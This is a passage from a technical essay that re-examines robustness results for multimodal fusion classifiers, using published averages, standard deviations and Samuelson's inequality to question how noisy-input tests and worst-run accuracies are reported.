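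| Missing text | (nothing) | Everything, including the length | An empty input |

The effect of each text perturbation depends on the task. Shuffling the words of a recipe hardly matters, because the ingredients are often enough to identify the dish. Shuffling matters much more for sentiment, because "not bad, good" and "not good, bad" contain the same words but have opposite meanings. Typos barely slow a human reader, but a text network may split "noodels" into fragments it has rarely seen together and fail to recognize the word.

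An ideal classifier would do at least as well when words are blanked as when they are dropped or randomly replaced with the same probability. Deleting the underscores from a blanked recipe gives the version with dropped words, and filling them with random words gives the version with replacements. Recovering the blanks from either version requires guessing, because nothing marks where a word is missing or which words are false. A real network may do worse with blanks, especially if it never saw a line of underscores in training.

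The underscores also make the damage easy to measure. A few lines of code could count them in a recipe and lower the text classifier's weight accordingly, without estimating uncertainty. A fusion method that succeeds on blank text may have learned something more general than detecting underscores, but this test can't show whether it has.

Unlike a blank, a plausible wrong word doesn't show that the text has been altered. If the recipe paired with a photo of pho reads "Simmer pork bones with soy sauce, pour over wheat noodles", a text classifier may predict ramen with high confidence, and only the photo shows that the text is wrong. Words drawn at random by frequency are easier to detect than plausible wrong words but harder to detect than blanks. Many of them will be words like "the" and "of", so the text as a whole looks odd even though no single word is marked as false.

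A missing text is easy to detect, and late fusion can handle it by setting the text weight to zero and using the photo alone. A completely blank text carries almost as little information, but the text network still produces scores for all 101 dishes and may favour one strongly. A blank text also preserves the number of words, a clue that is lost when the text is missing.

### When the noise enters training

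A model can learn to discount blanks only if its training data contains them. Jiang and colleagues write that their text noise can be applied to training, validation and test data, while their noise on sound and video affects only the test data. Their results suggest that some of the models were trained on damaged text and that this had bad consequences.

The evidence comes from CMU-MOSI, a set of more than 2,000 video clips labelled by sentiment. The table shows percentage accuracy in telling positive clips from negative ones. Jiang and colleagues propose the RCE method. The noise is Gaussian for sound and video except in the last row.

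| Method | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCE | 89.31 | 87.02 | 80.76 | 72.82 |
| QMF | 88.40 | 86.41 | 77.56 | 68.09 |
| KAN-MCP | 88.85 | 85.80 | 77.71 | 42.29 |
| ITHP, salt-and-pepper noise | 88.40 | 42.29 | 46.26 | 61.83 |

At ε = 10, KAN-MCP does worse than a coin toss, with an F1 score of 25.14%. This score combines precision and recall and weights each class by its size. A model that gives every clip the same answer gets exactly this score when 42.29% of the clips have that label. If $p$ is the share of clips with that label, the model's accuracy is $p$ and its weighted F1 is $2p^2/(1+p)$.

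Noise in the test data alone can't easily explain this. The rule leaves about half of the texts untouched, and KAN-MCP reaches 88.24% from text alone, so a model trained on clean data should still have classified most of the untouched clips correctly. ITHP's results are even harder to explain that way. It gives every clip the same answer at the mildest severity, when the rule replaces only about 5% of all tokens, and then improves as the noise gets stronger. Most likely, the experimenters trained a separate model for each severity and some of the training runs failed.

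RCE leads KAN-MCP by more than 30 points at ε = 10, mostly because RCE trained successfully. It leads QMF, which did not collapse, by 4.7 points.

The same setting also damages some modalities more than others. For sound and video, Jiang and colleagues scale the Gaussian noise to the spread of each clip's features and multiply it by ε/10. At ε = 10 the noise is as large as the normal variation in the features, which leaves some signal, while a selected text loses every token. Text is also the most useful modality in this dataset. QMF scores 87.63% with text alone and 88.40% with all three modalities. Most of the drop at high severity probably comes from the text.

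### Noise and absence

A model that handles noisy text well may still do badly when the text is blank. *InfMasking* reports results for both cases. The InfMasking method sets random parts of each modality's features to zero during training and still requires the fused result to support the right label. This resembles word dropout, but it zeros the encoder's output instead of the words. The baseline is the same network trained without this masking.

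The supplementary test makes 32 comparisons for each kind of damage, covering four datasets, two modalities and four nonzero severities. InfMasking is more accurate than the comparison model in all 32 with Gaussian noise on the features, in 29 when blocks of features are deleted, in 28 (with one tie) when features are deleted at random, and in 27 when modalities are removed.

The highest severity of that last test removes one modality completely. At that level, InfMasking wins six of the eight comparisons. Its two losses, both with the text removed, are on MOSI, the sentiment dataset described above, and MAMI, a collection of memes labelled for misogyny. The table compares these results, in percent, with the average accuracies on undamaged inputs in the main experiments.

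| Dataset and input | InfMasking | Same network without masking |
|---|---|---|
| MOSI, undamaged | 75.9 | 72.9 |
| MOSI, text removed | 47.33 | 53.21 |
| MAMI, undamaged | 69.3 | 63.4 |
| MAMI, text removed | 61.53 | 64.90 |

So a method can lead in every noise comparison and still fall behind when a modality is absent. A test of robustness to noise therefore can't replace a test of robustness to a missing modality.

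The loss on MOSI is the weaker example because both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing between positive and negative. The gap may depend mainly on which answer each model tends to give when it has little information.

The MAMI results are more informative. Removing the text changes the comparison model's result by only 1.5 points, well within the standard deviation of 3.4 points between its ordinary runs, so it apparently made little use of the text. InfMasking loses almost eight points, which suggests that it had learned to use the text and the picture together. The paper also reports that the share of the model's output attributed to interactions between modalities rises from 3.81% without masking to 6.73% with it, which supports this reading.

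The masking also leaves gaps in many texts but rarely removes a whole modality, so the model gets little training on a missing one. It zeroes each token independently, with a probability of about 60% in the best setting for MOSEI, a larger sentiment dataset. At that rate, a text of 20 tokens would be fully masked only about once in 27,000 draws.

The 32 wins under Gaussian noise also need some caution, because they compare absolute accuracy and InfMasking already leads on undamaged data in all four datasets. In a separate experiment with noise on the MOSI text input, its lead is 3.0 points without noise, 5.7 points at a noise level of 0.25 (71.7% against 66.0%), and 2.8 points at a level of 1.00 (58.6% against 55.8%). Masking thus made the model more resistant to mild text noise, but under the strongest noise the model lost about as much accuracy as the comparison model.

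## What the average averages over

The averages in the QMF and PDF tables are means over repeated runs. Each run's accuracy is also an average over damaged and undamaged inputs, because the test apparently leaves about half the inputs of each modality undamaged. We can use the published figures to estimate accuracy separately for the damaged and undamaged inputs.

### Accuracy on the damaged inputs

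If the test damages a share $q$ of a modality's inputs, a classifier that uses only that modality has an overall accuracy of

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{damaged}}$$

With $q = 0.5$, this becomes

$$A_{\text{damaged}} = 2A - A_{\text{clean}}$$

The formula assumes that inputs are chosen for damage regardless of how hard they are to classify, and that the same trained model handles clean and damaged inputs. If $A$ is one point too high, the formula's estimate for the damaged inputs is two points too high.

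The table applies it to the averages in Cao and colleagues' main results. The Food-101 and MVSA rows in those results come from *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*.

| Input | Clean | Average, ε = 5 | Implied on damaged inputs | Average, ε = 10 | Implied on damaged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101, text | 86.46 | 67.38 | 48.3 | 43.88 | 1.3 |
| Food-101, photo | 64.62 | 34.72 | 4.8 | 33.03 | 1.4 |
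| MVSA, text | 75.61 | 69.50 | 63.4 | 47.41 | 19.2 |
| MVSA, picture | 64.12 | 49.36 | 34.6 | 45.00 | 25.9 |
| CREMA-D, sound | 58.67 | 54.66 | 50.7 | 43.01 | 27.4 |
| CREMA-D, video | 43.60 | 32.52 | 21.4 | 30.17 | 16.7 |

On Food-101 at ε = 10, damaged recipes are as useless as damaged photos. The same figures support the assumption that $q$ is one half. If accuracy on damaged inputs is exactly the guessing rate of 1 in 101, then $q$ is 49.8% for the recipes and 49.6% for the photos.

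At ε = 5, the text classifier keeps more than half of its accuracy on damaged recipes, while the photo classifier keeps about 7% of its accuracy on damaged photos. A fusion model therefore receives partly readable recipes and nearly useless photos. Raising ε to 10 can hardly make the photos worse, so almost all of the further damage is to the text. A plot of accuracy against ε for this dataset thus shows the effect of a different kind of damage at each step.

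On MVSA, the implied accuracy on blank texts is 19.2%, well below the one in three expected from guessing evenly among three sentiments. The classifier probably gives nearly every blank text the same label, so its accuracy is about the share of posts that have that label. If that label is rare, accuracy falls below one in three.

Blanking half the text lowers accuracy by 12 points for posts and 38 points for recipes, even though a long recipe has more words left. This may be because three broad sentiments are easier to tell apart from fragments than 101 dishes. The severity setting might also produce blanks differently from the rule that Jiang and colleagues describe.

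### Four kinds of pairs

A fusion model receives two inputs, so the test produces four kinds of pairs. If it chooses the damaged photos and the damaged recipes independently, each kind makes up a quarter of the test set. This gives a reference point for ε = 10. Imagine a model that ignores any ruined input and does as well with what remains as a classifier built for that input alone. With QMF's accuracy on clean pairs, it would score as follows on Food-101:

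| Photo | Recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 92.92 (QMF on clean pairs) |
| Ruined | Intact | 86.46 (text-only classifier) |
| Intact | Ruined | 64.62 (photo-only classifier) |
| Ruined | Ruined | 0.99 (guessing) |
| **Mean** | | **61.2** |

QMF's published average is 62.21%, slightly above this reference point.

The same assumptions let us estimate each method's accuracy when exactly one input is intact, the case dynamic fusion was designed for. We multiply the average by four, subtract the accuracy on clean pairs and the 0.99% for guessing, and halve what remains. The last column of the next table shows these estimates, which can be compared with 75.5%, the mean accuracy of the two single-modality classifiers.

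| Method | Clean | Average, ε = 10 | Reference | Implied with one input intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 88.20 | 49.86 | 60.1 | 55.1 |
| Late fusion, equal weights | 90.69 | 58.00 | 60.7 | 70.2 |
| DynMM | 92.59 | 59.68 | 61.2 | 72.6 |
| TMC | 89.86 | 61.37 | 60.5 | 77.3 |
| QMF | 92.92 | 62.21 | 61.2 | 77.5 |
| PDF | 93.32 | 62.83 | 61.3 | 78.5 |

With one ruined input, concatenation is about 20 points less accurate than a model that discards that input, and equal-weight late fusion is about five points less accurate. TMC, QMF and PDF are no less accurate than that model, and better weighting probably can't improve them much at this severity. A quarter of the pairs contain almost no usable information, and another quarter have no damage to detect.

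Gong and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their training method, MNL, brings QMF to 62.59% and PDF to 63.16%. It also raises late fusion with equal weights from about 58% to 62.06%, almost level with QMF. So a model can reach the reference point without computing weights for individual examples. Plausibly, MNL teaches the weaker classifier to give low scores to wrong dishes. If its scores are nearly equal across dishes when the photo is ruined, they hardly affect the total even at full weight.

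The reference point depends on the image and text networks used. If a better image network raised photo-only accuracy by ten points, the reference point would rise by 2.5 points with no change in the fusion rule. The upper limit is about 75.2%, for a model that correctly classifies every pair with at least one intact input and guesses on the rest. Further progress on this test could easily come from better networks, but in a table of averages the gain would appear under whichever fusion method used them.

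### Scores above the reference

The reference is an estimate of what good weighting achieves, not an upper limit, so a model can exceed it. QMF's lead of about one point is a total of 3.8 points across the four kinds of pairs, and PDF's lead totals 5.9 points.

Part of the lead may come from training. In PDF, for example, each classifier learns from its own errors and from those of the combined prediction, so the photo classifier inside the fusion model may differ from one trained alone. If the fusion model's classifier is better on intact photos, the model will outperform the reference on pairs with a blank recipe. A few damaged inputs may also remain slightly informative, since the implied accuracies of 1.3% and 1.4% are a little above guessing.

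The random choice of which inputs to damage is a weaker explanation. With 21,695 pairs, random variation in the sizes of the four groups changes a run's accuracy by only about 0.25 points, and averaging over several independent selections reduces this further. Differences between training runs could matter more. The reference also combines figures from separately trained models, so gaps of a point or less between a method and its reference mean little.

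### The other readings of "50% of the modalities"

The calculation depends on how the test pairs up damaged photos and recipes, which the papers don't specify. Let $s$ be the share of pairs in which both inputs are damaged. If the test damages half the photos and half the recipes, $s$ is also the share with no damage, and the remaining $1-2s$ have exactly one damaged input. The reference for QMF is then

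$$R(s) = s\,(92.92 + 0.99) + (1-2s)\,75.54$$

If the test selects the inputs to damage independently, $s = 0.25$ and the reference is 61.2%. If it damages exactly one input in every pair, $s = 0$ and the reference is 75.5%. If it damages both inputs in half the pairs and neither in the rest, $s = 0.5$ and the reference is 47.0%.

The published scores make the last interpretation very unlikely. To average 62.21% with half the pairs intact, QMF would have to classify 31.5% of the ruined pairs correctly, even though it does little better than guessing from either input alone.

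The reading with exactly one damaged input is harder to exclude, because it predicts the same single-modality accuracies as independent selection. If it is right, even the best methods have a lot of room to improve, since PDF with MNL would be more than 12 points worse than a model that discards the damaged input. But then it would be odd that TMC, QMF, PDF and the three MNL variants all score between 61.4% and 63.2%, close to the reference for independent selection. Setting $R(s)$ equal to QMF's score gives $s = 0.23$, which is also close to independence.

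Jiang and colleagues adapted the QMF test, and their version selects texts for damage with a random draw separate from the draws for sound and video. This gives some outside support for independent selection, which is the most likely reading, but doesn't confirm it because their code may differ from QMF's in this respect.

### The same calculation on other datasets

On MVSA, the reference depends on a model's accuracy when both inputs are ruined. Every four points of accuracy on those pairs add one point to the average. For QMF, the reference is 59.3% if accuracy on those pairs equals the 19.2% implied for blank texts, and 62.8% if it equals one in three. QMF's published average of 61.28% falls within that range, and PDF's 63.09% falls within its range of 59.7% to 63.3%. Equal-weight late fusion scores 55.16%, well below its range. As on Food-101, the leading methods seem to do about as well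 as a model that ignores ruined inputs.

CREMA-D leaves more room for improvement. If accuracy on pairs with both inputs damaged equals the 27.4% implied for noisy sound alone, the reference is about 48% for every method below. PDF reaches 47.84% and TMC 46.79%, but QMF scores 41.60%, not far above late fusion at 39.15%. The test at ε = 10 therefore still separates good weighting from bad on this dataset, and QMF doesn't repeat its success on Food-101.

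On NYU Depth V2, the calculation gives implausibly high accuracies for pairs with one damaged input. The implied accuracies on damaged inputs are about 28% for one modality and 26% for the other. If accuracy is 28% when both inputs are damaged, late fusion's average of 60.55% in Cao and colleagues' runs implies 72.3% when one is damaged, which is higher than its 70.03% when both are intact. PDF's results imply 75.6% with one input damaged, compared with 71.37% with both intact.

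Damage shouldn't help, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Cao and colleagues ran the fusion methods themselves but took the single-modality figures from the QMF paper. If their noise was weaker than the QMF paper's, their damaged inputs carried more information than the ones behind the copied figures. Weaker noise would also help explain the 8.6-point gap between the two groups' late fusion results. The two groups may also have selected the damaged inputs differently. In either case, the copied single-modality rows are not a reliable baseline for the fusion rows in the same table.

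### Pairs on which the weights matter

The average also includes many pairs on which the fusion weights cannot change the answer because the photo classifier and the text classifier agree. If both give pho their highest score, any non-negative weights that add up to one also give pho.

Cao and colleagues measured accuracy on such disagreements. On Food-101, PDF was right in 95.53% of them, QMF in 93.77% and late fusion in 89.31%. On MVSA, PDF was right in 77.49%, QMF in 73.45% and late fusion in 60.58%. PDF's lead over late fusion on MVSA is almost 17 points, compared with 3 points in the clean average.

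This measure is closer to what the theory of dynamic fusion is about, but its description is incomplete. PDF's accuracy on disagreements in Food-101 is higher than its accuracy on all clean pairs (93.32%). That would be strange if the disagreements included pairs that both classifiers get wrong, so Cao and colleagues probably counted only pairs that exactly one classifier gets right. They also don't state the noise level. Each method trains its own classifiers, so each has a different set of disagreements, and some sets may be easier to resolve than others.

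### Averaging over severities and kinds of damage

The chosen share of damaged inputs affects how much robustness counts in the average. At ε = 10 on Food-101, QMF leads late fusion by 4.2 points. By the four-case calculation, about 3.7 of these points come from pairs with exactly one damaged input, and the rest come from QMF's higher accuracy on clean pairs. If only 5% of photos and 5% of recipes were damaged, QMF would lead by 2.7 points, 2.0 of which would come from clean pairs. The clean column is therefore more useful than the noisy ones to someone who expects few damaged inputs.

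Averaging again over the three severities would weight the result toward clean data. All inputs are clean at ε = 0 and half are clean at ε = 5 and ε = 10, so two thirds of the inputs would be clean. The average could also hide changes in opposite directions. In Gong and colleagues' results on Food-101, adding MNL to QMF raises accuracy by 0.13 points at ε = 0, lowers it by 0.62 at ε = 5 and raises it by 0.38 at ε = 10. These changes average to −0.04 points, which would make MNL appear to have almost no effect.

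The gap between methods can almost disappear when noise severity varies within an example. When Cao and colleagues varied the noise over time in CREMA-D recordings, PDF scored 61.40% and late fusion 60.80%, a gap of 0.6 points, compared with 8.7 under constant noise at ε = 10. Both scores are within two points of the clean results, so the noise was probably mild on average, or left enough clear moments for the models to recognise the emotion.

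Averaging over severities smooths out some of the random variation between results and makes it harder to pick the one severity at which a new method looks best. The average is also a reasonable estimate of accuracy in use if the mixture of damage in the test resembles the mixture that users will meet. A test that gives each severity an equal share is unlikely to match that mixture.

Averages over kinds of damage have similar problems. On Food-101 at ε = 5, TMC beats late fusion by 5.4 points under Gaussian noise but trails it by 0.1 under salt-and-pepper noise. Its mean lead would be 2.7 points, which is not close to either result.

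Sometimes the separate scores can't be recovered from the average. *Addressing Missing and Noisy Modalities in One Solution* (2026) tests UMQ, a method for judging sentiment from video, with two kinds of feature noise that are absent from its ordinary training: Laplace noise, which resembles Gaussian noise but has more extreme values, and noise that sets random features to zero. The test picks one kind at random for each example and reports a combined score at each noise rate from 10% to 70%. This score summarizes performance on unfamiliar noise, but a reader can't tell from it whether UMQ handles both kinds fairly well or one well and the other badly. On Food-101, by contrast, the accuracy on clean inputs is known, so the formula can recover the accuracy on damaged ones.

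A count of wins hides failures in the same way. *InfMasking* wins 116 of 128 comparisons, but that total doesn't show its two losses with the text removed. Those losses may matter most to a user whose texts are often missing.

A model that ignores one modality can look robust when its scores are averaged over tests that damage different modalities. *The More, the Merrier* adds noise to images and audio in separate tests. Two competing methods, GRAM and TRIANGLE, are almost unaffected by noisy audio, probably because they make little use of audio. With noisy images, both do worse than a model that uses only one modality. A single score for both tests would hide this difference and its likely cause, the methods' heavy reliance on the image.

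The share of damaged inputs and the strength of the damage are also easier to interpret separately. *QA-MoE* uses separate probabilities for blanking each word and for removing a whole modality. Blanking half the words in every text and removing every second text both delete half of all words on average, but the first leaves every text in fragments, while the second leaves half the texts intact and the other half empty. At ε = 10 the blanking rule works the second way, and at ε = 5 it mixes the two.

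In both noise experiments of *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep*, the proposed method, VGMR, outperforms the two comparison models, and its lead grows as the noise gets heavier. Varying the share of noisy features is informative here because the noise replaces part of each example. If a test instead damages whole inputs to a single-modality classifier, the mixture formula makes accuracy linear in $q$, so testing more than two values of $q$ adds no information about the model.

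The most transparent solution is to report every combination. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) blurs images at six levels and replaces 0% to 100% of the words in a text in six steps. It tests every example under all 36 combinations, so clean and damaged inputs are never averaged into the same score. A word replaced at one level keeps the same replacement at all higher levels, so the text gets steadily worse instead of changing at random from level to level. The four kinds of pairs in the fusion test correspond to the corners of such a grid. With the accuracy for each cell, a reader could calculate the average for any expected mixture of damage.

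## The lowest accuracy among repeated runs

The "worst" accuracy is almost certainly the lowest across seeds, with the severity, kind of corruption and test set held fixed. Neither paper states this, but the tables support it. The worst accuracy is below the average even at ε = 0, where there is no corruption, so it can't be the accuracy under the most damaging corruption. The MVSA figures also appear to come from single runs. Cao and colleagues' main results include 24 worst accuracies for MVSA, of which 23 equal a whole number of correct answers out of 519 posts and the other is off by 0.01. A single run always gives such a fraction, but an average over several runs usually doesn't.

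*Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data* repeats its experiments 10 times on NYU Depth V2 and SUN RGB-D, 5 times on MVSA and "over 3 times" on Food-101, which most readers will take to mean three. Predictive Dynamic Fusion (PDF) uses five seeds throughout.

This reporting is fairly detailed for the field. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) found that most papers summarize repeated runs with a single value such as the mean, some without a standard deviation, and that only a few give the average, worst and best results together. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) also notes that many recent papers give only an average over seeds.

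### Why runs differ

A new seed changes the starting values of new layers, the order of the training examples, and which units dropout switches off. In the noisy columns, it may also change which test inputs are damaged and how. Runs with the same seed can still differ, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time (*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, 2026). The finite test set also adds variation. Two models that would be equally accurate on an endless supply of recipes can score differently on 21,695 of them, because they get different borderline cases right.

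Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much of the variation between runs comes from the finite test set. He trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs. Independent errors on different photos would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, which accounts for nearly all of the variation. Jordan estimated that the models' accuracy on unlimited new photos varied by only 0.033 points. Runs in the top quarter on one half of the test photos had little advantage on the other half, where they beat the average by 0.02 points.

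He found two exceptions, both relevant here. The first was unstable training. Over 1,000 runs of BERT-large on a paraphrase-recognition task, the standard deviation was 2.24 points, of which he attributed 2.08 to real differences between the models. For the smaller BERT-base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. The second was a test set unlike the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ordinary photos, real accuracy varied by 0.034 points on similar photos and by 0.257 on sketches. Training a model on clean photos and testing it on noisy ones creates a similar mismatch.

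Jordan's idea gives a simple check on the fusion results. Suppose that, over random training and random noise, a model's success on one example is independent of its success on the others. Example $i$ then contributes a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of runs that get it right. For $N$ examples and an average accuracy $A$, the standard deviation of a run's accuracy can't exceed

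$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}$$

A standard deviation much larger than this limit means that some runs are better overall than others. The table compares the limit with the standard deviations, in percentage points, that Cao and colleagues list in rows they took from the QMF paper.

| Dataset and method | ε | Average | Limit | Reported s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101, late fusion | 0 | 90.69 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
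| Food-101, late fusion | 5 | 68.49 | 0.32 | 3.37 |
| Food-101, QMF | 0 | 92.92 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Food-101, QMF | 5 | 76.03 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| MVSA, late fusion | 0 | 76.88 | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| MVSA, late fusion | 5 | 63.46 | 2.11 | 3.46 |
| MVSA, QMF | 0 | 78.07 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| MVSA, QMF | 5 | 73.85 | 1.93 | 1.42 |

On clean data, the finite size of the test set could explain all the variation between runs. With noise, late fusion on Food-101 varies more than ten times as much as test-set size can explain. Unless part of the noise is shared across a whole run, the trained models must differ in how well they handle damaged inputs, even though they are almost equally accurate on clean pairs. QMF varies much less.

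Average and worst accuracy can also differ for reasons unrelated to corruption. In the QMF paper's results for MVSA, a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a post but ignores their order, has an average of 48.79% and a worst run of 35.45% at ε = 0, where there is no noise. For 519 posts, the limit is at most 2.2 points whatever the average, and this gap is 13.3 points. At least one training run evidently went badly, so the worst column does not measure robustness to noise here.

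Other studies suggest that the balance between these sources varies from case to case. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model, changing only the seed, and found that the variation from training was about twice the error bar usually quoted for a finite benchmark. More training data doesn't reliably remove variation between runs. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) warns that this variation can jump at particular sizes as the training set grows.

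Separating the sources properly takes a different design. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, evaluates every trained agent on every map several times. Applied to fusion, the same approach would test each of $S$ trained models on the same $N$ pairs with $R$ separate draws of noise. The variance of the overall average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pair}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}\times\text{pair}}}{SN} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{SNR}$$

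The four terms represent, in order, differences between trained models, differences in difficulty between pairs, differences between models in which pairs are relatively easy, and random variation in the noise. Extra training runs don't reduce the second term. Extra noise draws reduce only the last term, but they take little compute because they don't require training another model. If each model is tested on only one draw, the last two terms can't be separated.

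### How the minimum depends on the number of runs

The lowest accuracy tends to fall as the number of runs increases, because every extra run is another chance to score lower, whereas the average becomes more precise without tending to rise or fall. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the expected minimum is 0.85 standard deviations below the mean for three runs and 1.54 below it for ten. For a method with a standard deviation of 2 points, going from three runs to ten lowers the expected worst accuracy by about 1.4 points without any change in the method.

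| Runs | Expected minimum, in s.d. below the mean | Chance that the next run is lower | Share of runs below the minimum, 90% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 25% | 54% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 17% | 37% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9% | 21% |
| 22 | 1.91 | 4% | 10% |
| 59 | 2.31 | 2% | 4% |

The last two columns don't depend on accuracy being normally distributed. If six runs come from the same process, each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the sixth has a one in six chance of scoring below the worst of the first five. For the upper bound, if a share $p$ of runs falls below some level, the chance that $n$ runs all land above it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 10% and solving for $p$ gives the bound. After five runs, one can be 90% confident only that at most 37% of future runs will score below the published worst.

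The QMF paper's worst columns for NYU Depth V2 and Food-101 are therefore not directly comparable, even apart from the difference in tasks. Minima are also noisier than averages. If accuracy is normally distributed across five runs, the minimum has a standard deviation 0.67 times that of a single run, compared with 0.45 for the mean. A difference between two methods in the worst column therefore needs to be about one and a half times as large as a difference in the average column to be equally strong evidence.

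### A limit on the gap, and rows that exceed it

For a given standard deviation, the lowest of $n$ numbers can lie only so far below their mean. The limit is known as Samuelson's inequality, and it takes a few lines to derive. Let $s$ be the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $n$, and let the minimum lie a distance $d$ below the mean. All deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other $n-1$ must add up to $d$. Their squares are smallest when they are all equal, at $d/(n-1)$ each. Therefore

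$$n s^2 \ge d^2 + (n-1)\left(\frac{d}{n-1}\right)^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\,d^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d \le s\sqrt{n-1}$$

This holds for any set of numbers, whether or not they are normally distributed. The limit is 1.41 standard deviations for three runs, 2 for five and 3 for ten. Many programs instead compute the sample standard deviation, which divides by $n-1$. That makes the limits stricter (1.15, 1.79 and 2.85), so the population formula is the more lenient check on the published tables.

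Some rows exceed even the lenient limit:

| Dataset and method | ε | Average | Worst | S.d. | Gap in s.d. | Limit for the stated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101, QMF | 0 | 92.92 | 92.72 | 0.11 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Food-101, QMF | 5 | 76.03 | 74.68 | 0.70 | 1.93 | 1.41 |
| Food-101, QMF | 10 | 62.21 | 61.76 | 0.25 | 1.80 | 1.41 |
| MVSA, text only | 5 | 69.50 | 65.70 | 1.50 | 2.53 | 2 |
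| Food-101, PDF | 0 | 93.32 | 92.84 | 0.22 | 2.18 | 2 |
| Food-101, PDF | 10 | 62.83 | 62.03 | 0.31 | 2.58 | 2 |
| CREMA-D, TMC | 5 | 54.42 | 45.16 | 3.34 | 2.77 | 2 |

Rounding to two decimals can't explain any of these gaps. Cao and colleagues ran 54 combinations of method, dataset and severity themselves, and 12 of them exceed the limit for five runs. Eight of those 12 are on CREMA-D and none are on NYU Depth V2. Five of the 18 MVSA results they took from the QMF paper also exceed the limit. The published columns are therefore inconsistent with the stated numbers of runs.

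The simplest explanation is that some rows come from more runs than the text states. "Over 3 times" can mean more than three, and QMF's Food-101 rows would fit with five runs, while the competing methods' rows on Food-101 fit with three. If QMF had more runs than its competitors, its worst-case accuracy was at a disadvantage, since more runs lower the expected minimum. The rows from Cao and colleagues would need up to nine runs, so ten runs everywhere would satisfy the inequality in every row of their main results.

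Judging by the averages alone, five runs is very plausible for NYU Depth V2 but implausible for MVSA. Five runs on 519 MVSA posts produce 2,595 answers, so their average accuracy must be a whole number divided by 2,595. PDF's clean average on MVSA is 79.94%, but 2,074 correct answers give 79.92% and 2,075 give 79.96%. None of the six MVSA averages from Cao and colleagues' own runs is attainable with five runs, though three miss by only 0.01 percentage points. On NYU Depth V2, which has 654 test scenes, 16 of their 18 averages are attainable and the other two miss by 0.01 points.

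Bookkeeping errors could also be responsible. If someone reruns an experiment and updates the average but not the worst, the columns will come from different sets of runs. The tables do contain small errors of this sort. In Cao and colleagues' paper, the labels for colour and depth on NYU Depth V2 are swapped between the main results and the appendix, and QMF's average on CREMA-D at ε = 5 is 56.06 in one and 56.60 in the other. The QMF paper's main and supplementary results disagree in places on SUN RGB-D. The worst figure could also be the lowest over several noise draws for each model, while the standard deviation describes the models' averages. That can't explain every case, because some of the rows above have no noise.

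This means a reader can't tell how many runs each method had. The reader needs that number to interpret a method's lowest accuracy, because more runs give more chances of a low result. The average accuracies are not in much doubt.

### The rerun on NYU Depth V2

Cao and colleagues' rerun of QMF and late fusion on NYU Depth V2 is one of the few places where two groups tested the same methods. At ε = 10 they got quite different results:

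| Source | QMF, average | Late fusion, average | QMF, worst | Late fusion, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMF paper, 10 runs | 55.60 | 51.99 | 51.07 | 44.95 |
| Cao and colleagues, 5 runs | 60.18 | 60.55 | 58.41 | 57.95 |

QMF goes from leading late fusion by 3.6 points in average accuracy to trailing it by 0.4. Its lead in worst-case accuracy shrinks from 6.1 points to 0.5, or 382 correct answers against 379 on 654 scenes. Late fusion also has a slightly higher average at ε = 0 and ε = 5.

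Different random seeds are unlikely to explain the 8.6-point rise in late fusion's average, since its standard deviation in the rerun was only 1.65. A difference in noise or training is more likely. Seeds alone can produce misleading differences, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016).

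The spread between runs also changed. Late fusion's gap between average and worst accuracy fell from 7.0 points in the original experiment to 2.6 in the rerun. The original had ten runs and the rerun five, but that should make the original gap only about a third larger, which explains a small part of the difference. By Samuelson's inequality, a gap of 7.0 points over ten runs requires a standard deviation of at least 2.3 points, and if the runs are normally distributed it would typically be about 4.6. The same rough calculation gives a standard deviation of about 2.9 points for QMF. On those figures, QMF's original lead in average accuracy was only about two standard errors, so it was fairly uncertain even before the rerun.

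QMF's weighting may still be useful. In the same group's runs, QMF beats late fusion by more than six points on CREMA-D at ε = 5. But on NYU Depth V2, its advantage depends on experimental details that the papers leave out.

PDF's lead on this dataset also looks less certain given the variation between runs. At ε = 10, PDF averages 62.56%, two points above late fusion, with standard deviations of 1.84 for PDF and 1.65 for late fusion. If the runs are unpaired, the lead is at most 1.8 standard errors, below the about 2.3 needed for significance at the conventional 5% level with five runs per method.

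### The best case for a worst column

A model trained only once may perform differently from the average of repeated runs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that changing only the training seed could make image models perform substantially differently on corrupted inputs. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on that work, adds that the models had nearly identical accuracy on the normal test set, while their results on such stress tests sometimes varied ten times as much.

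Late fusion on Food-101 has a standard deviation across runs of 0.12 points on clean pairs and 3.37 at ε = 5. A developer who trained several models and kept the one with the best clean accuracy would have almost no protection against picking a fragile one. Reporting the lowest accuracy at least shows that fragile runs exist, which an average alone doesn't. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) similarly argues for reporting the minimum over seeds, since people who operate a system get called out for its worst runs.

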